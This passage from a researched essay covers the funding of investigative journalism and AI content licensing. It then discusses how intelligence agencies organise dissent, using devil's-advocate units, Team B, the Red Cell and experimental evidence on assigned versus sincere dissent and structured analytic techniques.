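Philanthropy suits investigations because a foundation can count benefits to people who never subscribe. But donors may lose interest or favor certain subjects, and their money tends to go to cities. Medill counted 75 new local outlets in the past year, and its 2025 report found that the vast majority of start-ups were in metropolitan areas. One exception is Southern Illinois Source, which launched in October 2026 to cover areas without local news. Its starting grant was $100,000, less than half the cost of the North Carolina series.

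A local businessman founded the Baltimore Banner, a non-profit, with a large pledge. It employs 100 journalists and shows that readers will sometimes pay for local reporting, though this is easier in a wealthy city. Fewer than one in five Americans pays for news.

Public money could reach poorer places, but it makes reporters depend on the people they investigate. In July 2025 Congress withdrew $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting, after President Trump accused the broadcasters of bias. A tax credit with fixed rules is safer, because an official can't easily deny it to a critic. According to Rebuild Local News, Illinois has awarded more than $4 million in credits for over 260 journalism jobs, or about $15,000 per job.

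Licensing content to AI companies mostly benefits publishers with large archives and good lawyers. Only 2.9 percent of the fact-checkers in the network's survey had an agreement with an AI company. Like Meta's programme, licensing may also make a newsroom dependent on a company whose claims it should be checking.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, under threat of losing their shares in it. OpenAI then released most former staff from these agreements, which made it easier for them to speak about safety. Later that month, Vox's parent company signed a licensing deal with OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the deal changed Vox's coverage, but an editor who needs to renew such a contract has a reason to hesitate before publishing similar reporting.

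News organisations can also share the cost of testing AI products. In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The broadcasters had an interest in finding faults because they compete with chatbots for audiences. Unlike most testers, they also had a staff of reporters who already knew the right answers.

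## Organised dissent in intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies keep most of their reports secret, so few outsiders can point out their errors, and the agencies have to arrange for criticism themselves. Newspapers, by contrast, can correct one another because they publish what they find.

On 6 October 1973, the day Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the CIA told American officials in a bulletin that neither side seemed bent on starting a war. Israel's military intelligence had also thought war unlikely. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) recounts that the CIA's director, William Colby, blamed the failure more on how analysts had interpreted the facts than on a lack of facts. He wanted the agencies to create "an automatic challenge" to their own consensus.

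Analysts in one agency mostly read the same sources, take the same training and answer to the same superiors, so agreement among ten of them may be no stronger evidence than agreement among two or three independent checkers. An analyst who disagrees risks annoying a superior, while the benefit of a better report goes to everyone who relies on it. An agency that wants disagreement therefore has to fund it deliberately.

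### Five ways to arrange disagreement

| Form | Who disagrees | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Someone with orders to object | Argues against the main conclusion |
| Red team | People who take the adversary's point of view | Work out what the adversary might do |
| Competing team | A second group with the same data | Writes its own assessment |
| Structured technique | The original analysts | Follow set steps to test their own view |
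| Formal dissent | Anyone entitled to object who really disagrees | Records the disagreement in the report |

The devil's advocate began as a Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. CIA analysts used a red-team approach during the Vietnam War to judge how determined the Vietnamese communists were to keep fighting.

American intelligence agencies jointly write National Intelligence Estimates, which include formal dissent. A 2002 estimate wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in writing, but the majority's conclusion stood.

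### Israel's review unit

The Agranat Commission, an official inquiry into the 1973 failure, recommended a devil's advocate unit, and Israel's military intelligence set one up, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*. The unit's Aramaic name, Ipcha Mistabra, means roughly "on the contrary".

In September 2023 the unit's head argued that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation. The officer thought Hamas felt threatened by Israel's progress towards relations with Saudi Arabia and by signs of recovery in the rival Palestinian Authority. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a television report, reports that the officer sent notes to senior military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September and made the same case at meetings on 26 and 27 September. Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed about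 1,200 people.

This account relies on a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack. The officer warned of a confrontation, which is vaguer than an invasion. Military intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that the main failure was that the army, the security service and the politicians never considered that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion.

Some people outside the unit did raise the possibility of a large attack. The website Lawfare describes a junior officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids. IDA, an American research institute, quotes a senior intelligence officer's reply to a sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Leaders ignored these sincere objections as well as those from people assigned to object.

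By then the review unit had shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the military had also lowered the rank of the unit's commander and that the unit had lost its relevance.

Even a strong unit would have had trouble getting leaders to act. Suppose an attack occurs in one month out of 100. If the unit has to object every month, leaders learn nothing from the objection itself and can only judge its arguments. Now suppose the unit objects only when convinced, which happens in 80 percent of the months with an attack and 10 percent of the others. The chance of an attack, given a warning, is then about 7.5 percent, up from 1 percent. If mobilising troops costs 20 and would prevent damage of 1,000, leaders should mobilise whenever the chance is above 2 percent. But more than nine in ten warnings would be false alarms, and leaders could easily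 learn to ignore them.

### The American plan that went nowhere

Colby's staff tried a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, then asked senior intelligence managers about making the role permanent. Most opposed the idea. Some said a person playing a role drifts towards extreme positions. Others asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an objection that the agencies had no grounds to believe.

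The options ranged from one temporary challenger to an office as large as the group of senior officers who oversaw the estimates. Colby's staff found that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any effect. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, who coordinated the agencies for Colby, proposed appointing an advocate only for papers that were unusually important, controversial or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

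### Team B

The next experiment used competing teams. A board of outside advisers to the president believed the agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear weapons. In 1976 the CIA's new director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let three outside groups, together called Team B, examine the agencies' data. One studied Soviet air defences, one missile accuracy and one Soviet objectives.

Congress later investigated, and the main account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee found that the two technical groups had contributed constructively. But it judged that the group on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, represented only one segment of opinion, so the group's conclusion was "predetermined". The agencies had also sent fairly junior analysts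 to debate prestigious outsiders, and someone leaked the dispute to the press.

Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker, and pointed out that agencies could already record dissents. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had declined to say which side was right, and argued that nobody can judge the quality of an argument without doing so. He added that the estimates had long confined dissent to "little footnotes".

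People still disagree about Team B. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that the Soviet first-strike capability Team B stressed probably could not have brought any real political gain. Both may be right, since a critic can find a real flaw in a method and still exaggerate the threat.

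Whoever chooses the dissenters can largely determine which dissenting views are put forward. In 2005, the official commission on the Iraq intelligence failure recommended that agencies set up contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". According to Marchio, it also said these groups should not be limited to arguing for a harder line, which it considered a flaw of Team B.

### The Red Cell and the 2004 law

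Within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet created a unit called the Red Cell to think unconventionally. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* describes a small group, mostly of CIA analysts, that began with terrorism and came to cover most subjects. The unit was still operating in 2021. Its papers were meant to provoke thought and didn't give the agency's official view. One of them, written days before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, considered what might follow if Saddam Hussein accepted exile.

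This freedom lets the Red Cell publish ideas that a committee would reject, but it also makes the papers easy to ignore. Marchio refers in passing to the unit's success, but gives no evidence that it made the agency's estimates more accurate. The Red Cell already existed when the agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons in 2002, so having such a unit wasn't enough to prevent the error.

Congress then wrote dissent into law with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The Act requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the agencies, to make someone responsible for ensuring that they carry out alternative analysis "as appropriate". It also requires regular reviews of finished reports by someone who may not help to write them, and gives analysts in the director's office someone to approach about political pressure or bias.

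The words "as appropriate" leave much discretion, and the director chooses who fills all these roles. Congress later added a yearly survey of analysts about objectivity. The U.S. Code still required the reviews and the survey in May 2026.

### Experiments on sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Every participant favoured a low sum, but the researchers scripted the messages each one saw so that two of the others seemed to agree and one argued for a high sum. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

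The arguments were identical, but participants who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides more evenly. Those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own position.

In the other experiment, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested solutions. People came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only after sincere dissent. A devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when everyone knew the advocate believed the argument. These experiments measured what people thought of, not whether they reached the right answer, so they don't show that sincere dissent makes intelligence estimates more accurate.

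Assigning someone to play devil's advocate can improve decisions, even if a sincere critic would improve them more. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

Assigned dissent may work best where people already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three decide how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice when their members had started with different preferences and one member also played devil's advocate. The role may give people an excuse to say what they already think.

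### Experiments on structured techniques

The best-known structured technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then scores how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative scores count towards a hypothesis's total. Suppose five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one hypothesis, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another. The second hypothesis ranks higher under ACH because its total is −1 instead of −2, even though four of the five pieces are highly consistent with the first.

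In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in the technique and had to use it. All of them estimated the chance that a detainee belonged to each of four invented tribes, based on 12 characteristics such as age and language.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
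| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between ratings of evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random guesses would have had an average error of 33 points. The difference in error between the two groups could be due to chance. The ACH group was clearly better at recognising useful evidence, but this did not lead to better estimates.

Simple arithmetic helped more. If an analyst gives the four tribes chances of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, the total is 120, and subtracting 5 from each brings it to 100. Such corrections reduced the average error by 35 percent, and averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers brought the reduction to 61 percent. Averaging random numbers reduced their error about as much, so most of the extra gain came from cancelling out extreme guesses. However, larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, which didn't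 happen with larger groups of random numbers.

The task gave analysts exact probabilities, which real intelligence seldom provides, and the analysts had an average of only 14 months' experience. The results are therefore limited evidence about how ACH works on a real case, but there is little better evidence in favour of ACH. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether structured techniques improve their work.

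Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made two broader criticisms of structured techniques in 2018. The techniques aim to reduce biases such as overconfidence, but an analyst who is already too cautious needs the opposite correction. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work in which analysts' forecasts were underconfident. The techniques can also add random error, because they leave many steps to the analyst. For example, two people scoring whether evidence is "consistent" with a hypothesis may interpret the word differently.

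Gustafson, in *Structured Intelligence Analysis for the Modern Military*, replies that structured techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning better, more transparent and easier to defend, even if accuracy improves only a little. They also leave a written record that others can review. This is a good argument for writing the reasoning down, but not for choosing ACH over a simpler format. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose combining structured techniques with forecasting methods. If analysts stated probabilities, an agency could later score those probabilities and learn which techniques helped.

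### Why dissent loses its force

Assigned dissent can become a ritual in which everyone listens politely and nothing changes. One way to prevent this is to require more work. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing the case against buying it and then answer questions about their case. She considers this close to real dissent because the writers have to seriously consider that they may be wrong.

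People can lose their jobs for sincere dissent. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy. The council, which produces the intelligence agencies' joint estimates, had concluded the month before that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had claimed that it was, to justify deporting alleged members under a wartime law.

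Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that without evidence to justify the dismissals, analysts would conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. Analysts deciding whether to object will probably pay more attention to how the last objector was treated than to the legal safeguards for objectivity, which remained in place.

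Anonymity could protect dissenters. Before the Meeting's *Conviction by Proxy* argues that an anonymous doubt should carry more weight than an assigned one, because somebody really holds it. This argument is plausible but untested. In a small team, colleagues may also guess who wrote the anonymous doubt.

Leaders can also hear a warning and dismiss it. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that the worldviews and political priorities of Israel's civilian leaders help explain why the attack of 7 October surprised them. A better review unit can't fix this by itself. But an agency could require leaders to answer serious warnings in writing, so that ignoring one would at least leave a record.

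### Asking an AI to disagree

A user who tells a chatbot to criticise its own answer is arranging assigned dissent. Product on Purpose's *Authentic Dissent*, the documentation for an AI tool, makes this comparison and recommends finding a real dissenter when the stakes are high. It acknowledges that the evidence comes from groups of people. Readers may react differently to a program's objections than to a colleague's.

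Marchio lists the growing use of AI among the changes that make intelligence analysis harder. If an agency used one model both to draft an assessment and to attack it, the criticism might rest on the same mistakes as the draft and also lack conviction. Specific objections could still be useful. If one objection is that two reports cited in the draft come from the same informant, an analyst can check this by looking up the reports.
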